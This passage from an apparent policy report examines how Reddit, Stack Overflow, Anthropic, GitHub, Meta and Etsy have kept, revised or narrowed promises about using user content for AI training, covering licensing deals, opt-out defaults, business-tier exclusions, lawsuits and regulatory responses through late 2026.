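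Davisson was probably right about users' expectations, because hardly anyone who posted on Reddit in 2012 could have imagined that a company would pay to train a language model on the post. A statement by Reddit that misled them is much harder to find, because the licence users granted it had always been broad and Reddit had never said it would not sell access. Their complaint resembles that of the Adobe Stock contributors, though Adobe at least paid the contributors a bonus. Reddit let some of its most active users and moderators buy shares at the offering price, but gave them none of the licensing revenue.

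Reddit kept signing deals despite the inquiry. In May 2024 it agreed to give OpenAI live access to its posts. In return, OpenAI would provide AI features for the site and advertise on it. Robison noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had held 8.7% of Reddit before the share sale.

### A pledge about deleted posts

A week before the OpenAI deal, Reddit did make a data-use pledge, in a policy on public content. It promised not to license private messages or other non-public material. It also said its partners would have to respect users' decisions to delete posts and could not use the content to identify people.

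Deleting a post gives users limited control over its use in AI training. If someone deletes a post about an illness, a licensed AI developer can remove it from its stored data and leave it out of the next training run, but can't easily remove its influence from a model it has already trained. Users also can't check that the developer has deleted the post, so they have to rely on Reddit to enforce its contracts.

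At about the same time, Reddit began to shut out companies without a contract. In late June 2024 it changed its robots.txt file to refuse all crawlers. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Google was now the only search engine that worked on Reddit, and that Google's testing tool seemed to receive a different version of the file. He thought the licensing deal was the likely reason but said nobody had confirmed it. Reddit denied the connection, saying it had been talking to several search engines and that some would not make enforceable promises about how they used its content, including for AI.

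Both accounts could be partly true. Reddit could hardly charge some companies for its posts while letting others collect them for free, and it could not promise users that AI developers would respect deletions if those developers had never signed an agreement. Either way, people who had posted publicly so that anyone could find their answers now had a smaller audience.

### What the deals are worth in 2026

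Licensing has grown, but Reddit still earns most of its money from advertising. It reports licensing fees under "other revenue", together with smaller items such as subscriptions. This category brought in $43 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 24% on the year before (Reddit, 2026). *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* reports that it rose to $48 million in the third quarter, out of total revenue of $895 million (Rijo, 2026). Even if all of it came from AI developers, licensing would supply only about 5% of Reddit's revenue.

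Investors care about licensing more than that share would suggest. By September 2025, Reddit was in early talks with Google about a second deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Reddit announced its results on 30 July 2026 but no new licensing deals, and its shares fell 21% the next day, their steepest one-day fall since they began trading, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

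The talks are difficult because Google now uses Reddit's posts in a way that reduces visits to Reddit. Google's AI Overviews answer questions at the top of the search page, so fewer people click through to the original discussions, where Reddit sells advertising. By July 2026, with the first deal near its end, Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Reddit's executives reportedly want Google to pay by usage instead of a flat fee. They also want chatbots to name Reddit as their source and send people to the site, which is close to what Stack Overflow's users had asked for.

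On 29 October 2026, Reddit announced that it would start requiring people to log in, after 20 years in which anyone could read the site. In the second quarter, 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily users were not logged in (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years*). The first tests will take place outside the United States (Bell, 2026, *Reddit will force users to log in*). Logged-out visitors will still be able to see the homepage (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*), and Reddit co-founder Steve Huffman wants people who arrive from a search engine to see the post they clicked on.

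Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, lists better ad targeting and stopping AI developers from scraping (automatically copying) the site's pages among Reddit's reasons for requiring logins. Search traffic was already falling so fast that Reddit warned it might lose more than a tenth of its daily users by the end of the year, and most of its revenue comes from logged-in users. Selling posts to AI developers is therefore only part of the explanation. Still, Reddit has ended or is ending free API access, open crawling and much of the reading people could do without an account, and it had never promised to keep any of them.

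### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit has also sued companies it accuses of taking posts without paying. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company's bots had copied Reddit posts to train the chatbot Claude. Reddit made five claims, including breach of contract and trespass, but did not claim copyright infringement. Its users own the copyright in their posts, and a company with only a non-exclusive licence generally can't sue for infringement.

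Anthropic argued that Reddit's scraping claims were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court. The ruling could matter a great deal because fair use, which helped AI developers in lawsuits over books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Thompson also wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, but she was deciding only where the case should be heard, and relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

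Reddit's pledge about deleted posts is relevant to this case. Thompson described some of the claims as being about interference with Reddit's privacy promises to its users. A developer that scrapes the site has no contract requiring it to remove posts that users delete, so Reddit can argue that scraping harms users as well as its own revenue. That argument serves Reddit's interests, but users are better protected when a developer licenses their posts than when it scrapes them.

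In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping firms, including SerpApi, accusing them of taking its posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit itself. A federal judge in Manhattan ruled on 31 July 2026 that Reddit may try to prove most of its claims, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026).

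Mike Masnick criticized the second suit in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). The suit is worrying because Reddit does not own the posts, and the defendants allegedly collected them from pages that Google shows to everyone. If Reddit wins, platforms could gain control over copies of their users' writing far beyond their own sites. The users who wrote the posts are not parties to either case, and any damages would go to Reddit.

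### Stack Overflow's irrevocable licence

Stack Overflow's founders gave up that sort of control when they started the site in 2008. Everyone who posts there agrees to publish under a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets anybody reuse a work on stated conditions. Stack Overflow's version has two main conditions, attribution and share-alike. Attribution requires people who reuse an answer to credit its author, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. Share-alike requires them to publish any adapted version under the same licence.

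The licence allows commercial use. It is irrevocable, so someone who posts an answer cannot later withdraw permission from anyone who follows the conditions.

From 2009 the company also published a data dump, a free download of all the public questions, answers and comments on its sites. New editions usually came out every three months, and for most of that time the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, hosted them. Researchers used the dumps to study how programmers work, and AI developers used them as training data. The dumps also protected contributors, because if the company went bankrupt or began to treat its users badly, someone else could take the whole archive and start again.

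The licence gives contributors a legal permission that the company can't cancel, but it didn't oblige the company to keep providing the dump as a service.

### The missing dump of 2023

In late March 2023, Stack Overflow switched off the process that produced the dump without telling its users. They found out in June, when the next edition failed to appear. The company said it had paused the dump while it worked out how to stop language model developers from misusing the data. After angry protests, it published the missing edition before the end of June.

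The timing was bad for Stack Overflow because its volunteer moderators were already on strike over AI-written answers, which they thought the company was too reluctant to remove. In an open letter, quoted in The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024), they called such answers "a major threat to the integrity and trustworthiness of the platform". To many contributors, the company now seemed to be allowing AI-written text while restricting access to what people had written.

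Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, had said in April that AI developers should pay the communities whose work they used, and that the company would invest the money in the site. He also argued that the developers were violating the Creative Commons licence because they could not credit every person whose answers had gone into a model.

The argument about money is stronger for Stack Overflow than it was for Reddit. A programmer who gets working code from ChatGPT has no reason to visit the site where the model learned to write it. Stack Overflow loses a visitor, and perhaps a new question that would have helped the next person, while it still has to pay for its servers. But the argument about attribution would apply to any AI developer that trains on the answers, including one that pays Stack Overflow.

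### The OpenAI deal and the defaced answers

Stack Overflow signed a deal with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI in May. According to OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), OpenAI would use answers and feedback from the site to improve its models, and would show Stack Overflow's content in ChatGPT with credit. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to build its own AI product.

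OpenAI could have downloaded Stack Overflow's answers for free, so it was probably paying for convenience and legal safety. The paid API delivers new answers as they appear, in an easily processed form, and a contract makes a lawsuit from the platform less likely.

Some users were furious that nobody had asked them. Stack Overflow restricts deletion, so they replaced the text of their best answers with protest messages. A designer at Epic Games did this to his highest-rated answers. Moderators restored them within an hour and suspended his account for seven days, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*. Others reported the same treatment. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reproduces an email, which ITPro could not authenticate, telling a user that posts become "part of the collective efforts"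 of everyone who has contributed to them.

There is a fair argument for restoring the answers. Thousands of people may rely on a good answer, and others have often corrected it or written comments that make no sense without it. The rule against defacing posts also predated the OpenAI deal. But the company was using that rule against people whose unpaid work it had just sold, and suspending them didn't address their complaint.

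Some protesters invoked the right to be forgotten in European privacy law. This right covers personal data, and an explanation of how to sort a list is unlikely to be personal once the author's name is removed. Stack Overflow lets people remove their names from their posts, and the Creative Commons licence also allows authors to request this. Protesters could therefore remove their names but not their answers, and doing so would further weaken their claim to attribution.

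### Why the licence bound both sides

Suppose a programmer posted an answer in 2015, and a university downloaded it in the next data dump. In 2024 she wants to keep the answer away from OpenAI, but she can't, because the permission she gave when she posted it is irrevocable. Stack Overflow may keep publishing the answer, and she has no right to make the university delete its copy.

Stack Overflow also can't limit the answer to paying customers. The university may lawfully give its copy to anyone, including a rival website or an AI developer that has paid Stack Overflow nothing. Even if the company shut down its site, the answers in the old dumps would still be free to reuse.

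The licence leaves the company some control. Stack Overflow doesn't have to keep packaging the archive for download or let crawlers use its servers. Its terms of service also give it a separate, irrevocable right to exploit users' posts commercially, so its deals don't depend only on the public licence. It can therefore charge for fast access to new answers even though it can't take back the old ones.

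In July 2024 the company used this control to restrict the dump. It stopped sending new editions to the Internet Archive and instead offered them on its own site to logged-in users. To download a file, users had to confirm that it was for their own use and for projects that did not include training a large language model. The company reserved the right to refuse future downloads to anyone who passed the file on for that purpose.

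Many users objected that the Creative Commons licence forbids people who share a work from adding restrictions. The company had partly avoided this problem by threatening to cut off future downloads rather than revoke the licence. But the licence still allowed people to share the files they had, and volunteers began uploading new editions to the Internet Archive themselves. The condition has made the dump less convenient, but it can't keep the contents from a determined AI developer.

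### Did the authors get credit?

In 2009, Stack Overflow told websites that reused its answers to say where the material came from, link to the original question, name every author and link each name to the author's profile. The OpenAI announcement was vaguer, promising attribution "to the Stack Overflow community" without mentioning individual authors.

Whether ChatGPT gives even this much credit depends on how it produces an answer. When it searches the web and finds a Stack Overflow page, it can link to the page, where readers can see who wrote the answer. This is useful but falls short of the 2009 rules. When ChatGPT writes code from what it learned in training, it usually has no record of which answers contributed, and it may have learned a common technique from thousands of them. It provides no link in these cases, and neither company has shown how it could.

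So the companies could keep the promise to give credit in ChatGPT, at least for answers it looks up. They have not credited posts used in training, though the announcement can be read as never having promised that. The Decoder wrote that it remained to be seen whether ChatGPT would satisfy the community on attribution, and there is still no good reason to think it has done so for training.

Training on the posts without crediting their authors may not violate the Creative Commons licence. The licence's conditions apply only when someone needs permission under copyright law. If a court decides that training is fair use, an AI developer does not need the licence and does not have to credit anyone. The share-alike condition would not apply either, and even if training did need permission, a court would have to decide whether a model is an adapted version of the text it learned from. Chandrasekar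 was confident in 2023 that training without credit broke the licence, but his company then sold access to OpenAI without explaining how OpenAI would credit authors for training.

### How the two companies score

The five outcomes fit Stack Overflow better than Reddit, because Reddit had promised so little.

| What people relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reddit would not sell posts for AI training | No pledge existed, and the licence grant allowed it |
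| Reddit's API would stay free | A habit, which Reddit ended openly except for some users |
| Reddit's API would not change in 2023, as Selig says he was told | Replaced by revision |
| Reddit's AI partners must respect deletions | Kept, judging by the wording alone |
| Stack Overflow's answers stay under an irrevocable public licence | Kept |
| Stack Overflow publishes a regular, free data dump | Breached in 2023, restored, then narrowed in 2024 |
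| Authors on Stack Overflow get credit | Narrowed to credit for the community in ChatGPT |

The entry for Selig is generous to him because he describes a private remark about Reddit's plans, not a public pledge. If his account is accurate, Reddit gave him a misleading impression of those plans, but it announced the charge before collecting it.

The data dump is the most debatable entry. Stack Overflow had promised to share content rather than limit its use, and it had no contractual duty to publish on schedule. But it had done so for 14 years and had encouraged contributors to rely on it. In March 2023 it stopped without telling them, when they still had good reason to think the arrangement was in force. If it had announced the pause first, this would have been a revision. The July 2024 changes were more restrictive and lasted longer, but they count only as a narrowing because the company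 announced them openly.

The licence on the answers remained in force through all of this, but Stack Overflow deserves limited credit for that. It could change its rules for new posts but could not revoke the licence on old ones, and thousands of people already had copies of them.

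## Have AI developers kept their own promises not to train on conversations?

In August 2025, Anthropic replaced its promise not to train on conversations with Claude with a default that allows training. It could do this because the promise was in a privacy policy that the company could change after notifying users, whereas Stack Overflow could not revoke the licence on its users' old answers. Unlike Zoom and Adobe, which had made no pledge about AI training before their disputes, Anthropic withdrew an explicit one.

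### The old promise

Anthropic wrote in the version of its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect on 19 February 2025, "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models". Inputs are what a user types or uploads, and outputs are Claude's replies. The same sentence listed three exceptions. Anthropic could use conversations flagged for safety review to get better at catching misuse, it could use material that users had reported (for instance by rating a reply), and it could train on the conversations of users who had explicitly opted in.

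Anthropic's promise not to train on conversations was more than a year old when the company replaced it. The promise is worded identically in Anthropic's June 2024 policy and in its *Privacy Policy* (2024), which took effect that December. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that a dialog box also warned users about training when they rated a reply. But the policy allowed Anthropic to update it "from time to time" and said the company would give notice of material changes "as appropriate", so the promise was only secure until the next version.

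### The new choice

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of users who allowed it. The change applied to Claude's free plan and its two paid consumer plans, Pro and Max. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up, and anyone who had not decided by the deadline would have to do so before using Claude again. The deadline was originally 28 September, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), but Anthropic later moved it to 8 October.

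The pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on, according to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a briefing from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India. Users could click "Not now" to put off the decision. To accept the new terms without agreeing to training, they had to notice the switch and turn it off.

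Users who agreed to training also agreed to let Anthropic keep their data for five years, while the 30-day period still applied to everyone else. Anthropic said the longer period would support model development and safety work. The five-year period also applies to feedback, so if a user rates a reply, Anthropic can keep that conversation for five years even if the user refused training. Anthropic does not use deleted conversations in future training.

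The change applied only to new or resumed chats, so it did not affect most old conversations. Anthropic's help page says that the data it may use includes the entire conversation. If someone discussed an illness with Claude in June 2025 and asked one more question in the same chat that November, with the switch still on, Anthropic could presumably train on the June messages too, though the user wrote them under the old promise.

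### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's stated reasons were that training on real conversations would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make the company's systems for detecting harmful content more accurate.

The old policy already allowed some of the safety work, because Anthropic could train its safety team's models on flagged conversations. But a detector also needs examples of harmless conversations, or it will flag too many of them, and flagged conversations are a poor source of such examples. The safety reason therefore has some force, but unlike the first reason, it hardly explains why Anthropic needed ordinary chats to train Claude itself. When reporters asked what had prompted the change, the company referred them to its blog post, according to coverage quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic users face a new choice*.

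The main complaint was about the preset switch. The market research firm EMARKETER objected that it left users to opt out, and that people might accept the terms without realising that Anthropic would store their data for five years. Some Reddit users said they were reconsidering Anthropic because of the storage period. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, an article on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, called the change "quiet".

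Calling the change "quiet" seems unfair. Anthropic published a blog post, emailed its users and made everyone respond to a pop-up, whereas Zoom's customers went four months without noticing new terms. The objection to the switch is much stronger. Anthropic presented the change as "giving users the choice", but users could already opt in under the old policy, and the new policy changed the default. A window with two equal buttons and nothing selected would have offered the same choice, and would probably have produced much less training data.

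In the survey that Tao and colleagues cite, few chatbot users had opted out of training, and many participants misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do. The share who refused at Anthropic may well be higher, since people are more likely to refuse in a window they have to answer than in a menu they may never open. Whether a preset switch counts as valid consent is a separate question for regulators.

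Of the five outcomes, Anthropic's case fits revision. The company announced the new terms before they took effect, and no evidence has emerged that it trained on ordinary conversations while the promise was in force. But users can't rely much on a promise that lasts only until the data becomes useful enough, even if the company gives notice before withdrawing it.

### What the policy allows in late 2026

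Anthropic has not gone back to asking users to opt in before it trains on their conversations. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) records a minor update in January 2026 and a longer one in July, which covered identity checks and connections to other companies' apps. ConductAtlas captured a further version, dated 10 September, on 21 October 2026, and users still had to opt out of training.

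In the July entry, Anthropic wrote that "our commitments haven't" changed, and listed among them that users can control whether it trains on their conversations. That has been true since October 2025. The list omits the earlier commitment, under which users did not need to do anything to prevent this training.

Opting out also protects users slightly less than the old promise did. Under that promise, Anthropic could use flagged conversations to detect misuse and enforce its rules. A newer version of the clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, also lets it use them to "advance AI safety research", even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's help page, *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), still gives the narrower purpose.

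According to the help page, Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the switch is on. *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that turning the switch off keeps both new and stored chats out of future training, but does not remove them from models that Anthropic has already trained or from training that has already begun.

### How the other developers compare

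Anthropic was the last of six large US developers to start training on consumer conversations by default, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The Stanford researchers studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They collected 28 documents, including privacy policies, linked sub-policies and help pages, and classified the provisions by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's work. Most of the policies dated from May 2025, but the researchers also took account of Anthropic's later policy change.

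The researchers found that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, and their summary table marks the company as "Not Specified". They are also inconsistent about Google, which offered no clear way to opt out according to their text but did according to their table. The safest reading is that five of the six disclosed default training in their policies, and that at least Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI gave users a clear way to refuse.

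Of the six, only Anthropic had a general promise of this kind to withdraw in 2025. The others made narrower pledges, if any. Microsoft, for example, said it did not train on the contents of uploaded files or on data from logged-in users under 18. Anthropic's five-year storage period looks less unusual beside the other policies. Google's default was 18 months, but Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely.

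King and colleagues also found that developers often put important details outside the main privacy policy. OpenAI spread its rules on chat data over at least six documents. Most of the companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the other documents. A pledge on a help page is therefore easier to weaken without anyone noticing.

Tao and colleagues studied how AI developers' privacy policies change over time. They collected 74 versions of the policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in five countries, recovering earlier versions from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A program matched similar sentences in successive versions, and two of the researchers classified the resulting 3,463 edits, agreeing on 92.8% before discussing the rest. The policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software.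 Most edits added text, and the main causes of edits were product launches and regulatory action.

The study counts an edit that adds a product name the same as one that withdraws a pledge, so it can't show how often developers weaken a promise. The latest Anthropic policy it includes also dates from May 2025, three months before the company dropped its promise. But the study does show how often a company has a chance to reconsider its wording. Anthropic had kept its promise through three revisions in the year before that change.

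In September 2026, collecting conversations by default was still the norm. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses, and explained how users could opt out.

### GitHub follows

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, made a similar change seven months after Anthropic. Its assistant Copilot suggests code as people type. On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on Copilot interactions from individual users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. In a separate announcement, it listed the data it might use, including the code around the user's cursor, comments, file names and project structure.

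Whether GitHub had made an earlier promise is less certain. Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), a post on a Japanese developer blog, says GitHub had clearly stated that it would not train on data from any plan. GitHub's notices do not mention such a statement. If the post is right, GitHub also revised its policy to replace a pledge, with 30 days' notice.

GitHub kept the preference of anyone who had already refused to share this data for product improvement. Unlike Anthropic, it did not require other users to choose, so by default it trained on the data of anyone who ignored the notice and kept programming.

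GitHub was more open than Anthropic about what it stood to gain. It had already trained on interactions from Microsoft employees, and said programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages afterwards. It also defended the new default as consistent with "established industry practices". That description was accurate, and it suggests how the remaining promises come under pressure, because once most companies train by default, a company that does the same can call it normal.

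GitHub also said it would not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files of projects that only invited people can see. But when a programmer opens one of those files, Copilot reads part of it to suggest the next line, and GitHub may train on that part unless the programmer has opted out. GitHub explains this openly, but a user who remembers only that private repositories are excluded could easily think GitHub never trains on their private code.

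### Why businesses got a firmer promise

Both companies exempted their business customers from these changes. Anthropic's new terms did not apply to Claude for Work, to its government and education services, or to companies that build products on its models. GitHub excluded its Business and Enterprise plans and told those customers, "Your data will not be used for AI training."

King and colleagues found this division across the industry and called it a "two-tiered system", in which the general public has to opt out of training while business customers are excluded from the start. People who pay for Claude Max or Copilot Pro+ are still consumers under the terms, so the same training default applies to them as to free users.

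The evidence that the business pledges have lasted is uneven.

| Company | Consumer conversations | Business customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training unless the user opts out, since autumn 2025 | Outside the 2025 change and the July 2026 update |
| Microsoft | Training unless the user opts out, in the Copilot chatbot and, since April 2026, GitHub Copilot | GitHub excluded business plans in March 2026 |
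| OpenAI | Training unless the user opts out | Excluded unless the organisation opts in, according to its 2025 documents |
| Google | Training by default | King and colleagues found exclusion typical, but quoted no Google pledge |

Judging by wording alone, Anthropic and GitHub kept business data out of their new defaults in 2026. The OpenAI entry covers what the company promised in 2025, which is weaker evidence about 2026, and the study's general finding is not enough to settle Google's case. This record contains no evidence of a breach by any of the four, but outsiders can't inspect the training data.

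One good reason to expect business pledges to last longer is the form of the agreement. When an employer provides Claude to its staff, Anthropic generally acts as a "data processor", which means it handles personal data on behalf of the employer, and the employer decides what the data is for. GitHub's business customers likewise have a Data Protection Agreement. A large customer can negotiate such a contract and often gets a right to audit how the supplier handles its data, whereas a consumer accepts the standard terms and has no practical way to check that the supplier follows them.

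Businesses also have more to lose, and one decision by a company's managers can remove thousands of users who would otherwise have to read the notice and leave one by one. Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT after a leak of sensitive code, as Tao and colleagues mention. Some organisations also enforce the boundary themselves. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

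Business customers can also win better terms on matters other than training. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting enterprise users of its Mythos and Fable models keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Developers could still abandon the business pledge, since companies' code and documents would be valuable training data and contracts come up for renewal. For now, a developer that trained on this data would risk losing its largest accounts, and it can get similar material from its own staff, as GitHub did, or from consumers who leave the default training setting on. Some of those consumers use the products for work. A freelance programmer with a Copilot Pro subscription may handle a client's private code every day, and unless the client's repository belongs to an enterprise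 account, the freelancer's settings determine whether GitHub can train on those sessions.

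## How much does a backlash reverse?

Zoom and Adobe gave way to their critics within about two weeks, while Reddit kept its API prices and Anthropic kept its new default. Two more disputes began in autumn 2026. Meta put new terms for business accounts on hold three weeks after the first major press report about them. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, added a promise to its terms but kept the AI training permission its sellers had objected to.

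### Meta's crawling clause

Zoom had wanted rights over what people said in its meetings, and Reddit sold access to its users' posts, but Meta's new commercial terms covered material on other companies' websites. A company that kept a business account would authorise Meta to send scrapers and other automated software to any site associated with the company's products or services, and to return for updates. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the wording, including a sentence that let Meta use what it collected to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

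The terms would also have covered a local newspaper that posted its headlines on a Facebook page but had never bought an advertisement, because managing a page counted as business use, according to *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026). The newspaper would have given Meta permission to collect articles from the newspaper's own site. *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) found no way to refuse short of deleting the account. Norwegian publishers feared that Meta would even collect articles behind paywalls, according to *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (Colliander, 2026). They had some reason to, since the clause let Meta create "test credentials" to get into sites.

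Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, wrote on 16 October that the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, for use in ad and content recommendations. He added that the update was "not about scraping news sites", in a post quoted in The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press report. This explanation is believable, since an Instagram ad for a coat should show the new price when the shop cuts it. But Meta needs only the shop's product pages for that, whereas the clause covered any content on the site and allowed training. Zoom had defended its licence in much the same way, with examples that required far less than the licence allowed.

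Meta also said that the way it uses crawlers would not change. It told Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, that its edits did not broaden its existing rights and that site administrators could still give crawlers instructions in robots.txt, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026). The statement about existing rights is close to the truth for advertisers, since Kubicki notes that Meta's advertising terms of August 2025 already let it crawl their domains. But the general commercial terms, dated March 2024, had no crawling clause, so the newspaper in the example had not given that permission. Lawyers whom Nieman Lab consulted also thought the new terms might override robots.txt. A publisher that had accepted a contract allowing the crawling would certainly find it harder to complain that a crawler ignored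 the file.

Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission in the clause, Meta implicitly acknowledged needing it. That is a good debating point but weak evidence, because companies often ask for permissions they believe they don't need, simply to avoid a lawsuit.

Meta gave itself a new permission in its terms, as Zoom did in March 2023, but this time people noticed before the terms took effect. The change broke no pledge, because Meta had made none about these websites.

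### From the first report to the pause

According to *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026), Stephen Beale, who writes for the site The Steampunk Explorer, noticed the clause earlier in October. The wider protest began on 15 October, when Nieman Lab reported that three legal experts thought Meta could use the terms to argue that it may scrape news sites and train AI on their content.

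Press accounts differ on the order of what happened next. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026), a later Nieman Lab report, gives the fullest chronology. On Friday 16 October, Meta removed the word "train" and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products". The Verge dated the removal to Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny, but Nieman Lab's own report, quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026), specifies Friday afternoon. On 23 October, Meta moved the starting date from 30 October to 20 November. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) places the removal of "train" after this delay, which cannot be right because Nieman Lab had covered the removal six days before the delay.

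The pause is a little harder to date, because it was conditional in late October and had become definite by 5 November. On 28 October Stone promised a full consultation with industry groups and wrote that Meta would delay the terms again if the talks ran past 20 November. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats that statement as the start of the pause. Cole credits the Los Angeles Times with first reporting the change, on 3 November. On 5 November Meta took down the preview of the terms and confirmed that they would not take effect on 20 November.

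The edit of 16 October shows how little a company may give up by deleting the word people are angry about. Meta removed "train" from a list of permitted uses and left the others. As with old hosting licences, a company can argue that training a model is one way to improve a product. The limit to advertising and business products helps only somewhat. One of the four sets of terms in the update concerned generative AI for making ads, so a model that writes advertisements could well count as an advertising product. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a US publishers' group, had called the original terms "outrageous and probably illegal", and after the edit it still warned that the language might let Meta gather publishers' material for AI.

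### Courts and regulators

The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL) organised the first court case, which was brought by ten media companies, including the newspaper group Schibsted and the broadcasters NRK and TV 2. The Free Speech Center gives the number as 180, which probably includes companies that supported the case but didn't file it. On 28 October, the day of Stone's promise, the Oslo District Court issued a temporary injunction. It bars Meta's Irish subsidiary from making the change until there is a final ruling on whether it is lawful, according to ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026).

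MBL's chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, said the court had agreed that Meta holds a dominant position and that the terms are unreasonable, though this is the winning side's summary of a provisional decision. Even so, the injunction protects Norwegian publishers in a way that a statement from Meta could not, because Meta can no longer decide alone when to end the pause in Norway.

On 3 November, a São Paulo court then granted a request from three Brazilian media associations. It suspended the disputed terms, barred Meta from penalising media outlets and set a fine of one million reais a day if it disobeyed (The Straits Times, *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content*, 2026).

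In Britain, the CMA (2026) opened a formal investigation on 30 October into whether Meta is abusing a dominant position. It must first establish that Meta has one, and then consider whether requiring businesses to accept the terms imposes unfair trading conditions on them. It has made no finding and expects to gather information until January 2027.

The earlier delay, to 20 November, came after "active engagement with the CMA", according to the authority's announcement, so publishers' public anger was not the only pressure on Meta that week. The European Commission had also discussed the terms with Meta.

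### What a pause leaves open

In its notice of 5 November, Meta wrote that the updates "are now paused" and that it would provide a further update later, but it did not withdraw them. Stone had spoken of delaying the "implementation of the updated terms", which implies that some version of them would eventually apply. He committed Meta to a procedure without promising anything about the content of that version, so Meta could consult European publishers and then publish the same clause.

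MBL's demands, reported by The Free Speech Center, suggest what a real withdrawal would involve. The association wants Meta to commit in its terms to respect publishers' refusal to be scraped, and to use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement. It also wants Meta to assure publishers that they will not lose visibility on Facebook and Instagram if they refuse the new terms. Meta has not announced that it agrees to any of these demands.

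The existing terms, including the right to crawl advertisers' sites, stay in force in the meantime, but the CMA's investigation covers the "existing commercial terms, or revisions to those terms" (*Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms*, 2026). Rijo notes in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (2026) that this includes the contract businesses accept today. In Britain, the protest may therefore narrow a permission that Meta had held for over a year without much trouble.

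### Etsy's promise about copycats

Etsy's terms of 26 October 2026 expressly allowed the company and its partners to train AI on sellers' uploads, including their artwork and designs. Etsy presented this as a way to build better tools for sellers, help buyers find things and detect fraud. Morton (2026) reports in *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* that sellers feared the resulting models would compete with them, and that some announced they would close their shops.

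Etsy first tried to reassure sellers. On 16 November James Ossman, its vice president of customer operations, told them that Etsy did not train models designed to copy their work and that the new terms did not change its practices. A week later the chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, acknowledged that the company should have given sellers "more context". Etsy published revised terms the same day, which take effect on 16 December.

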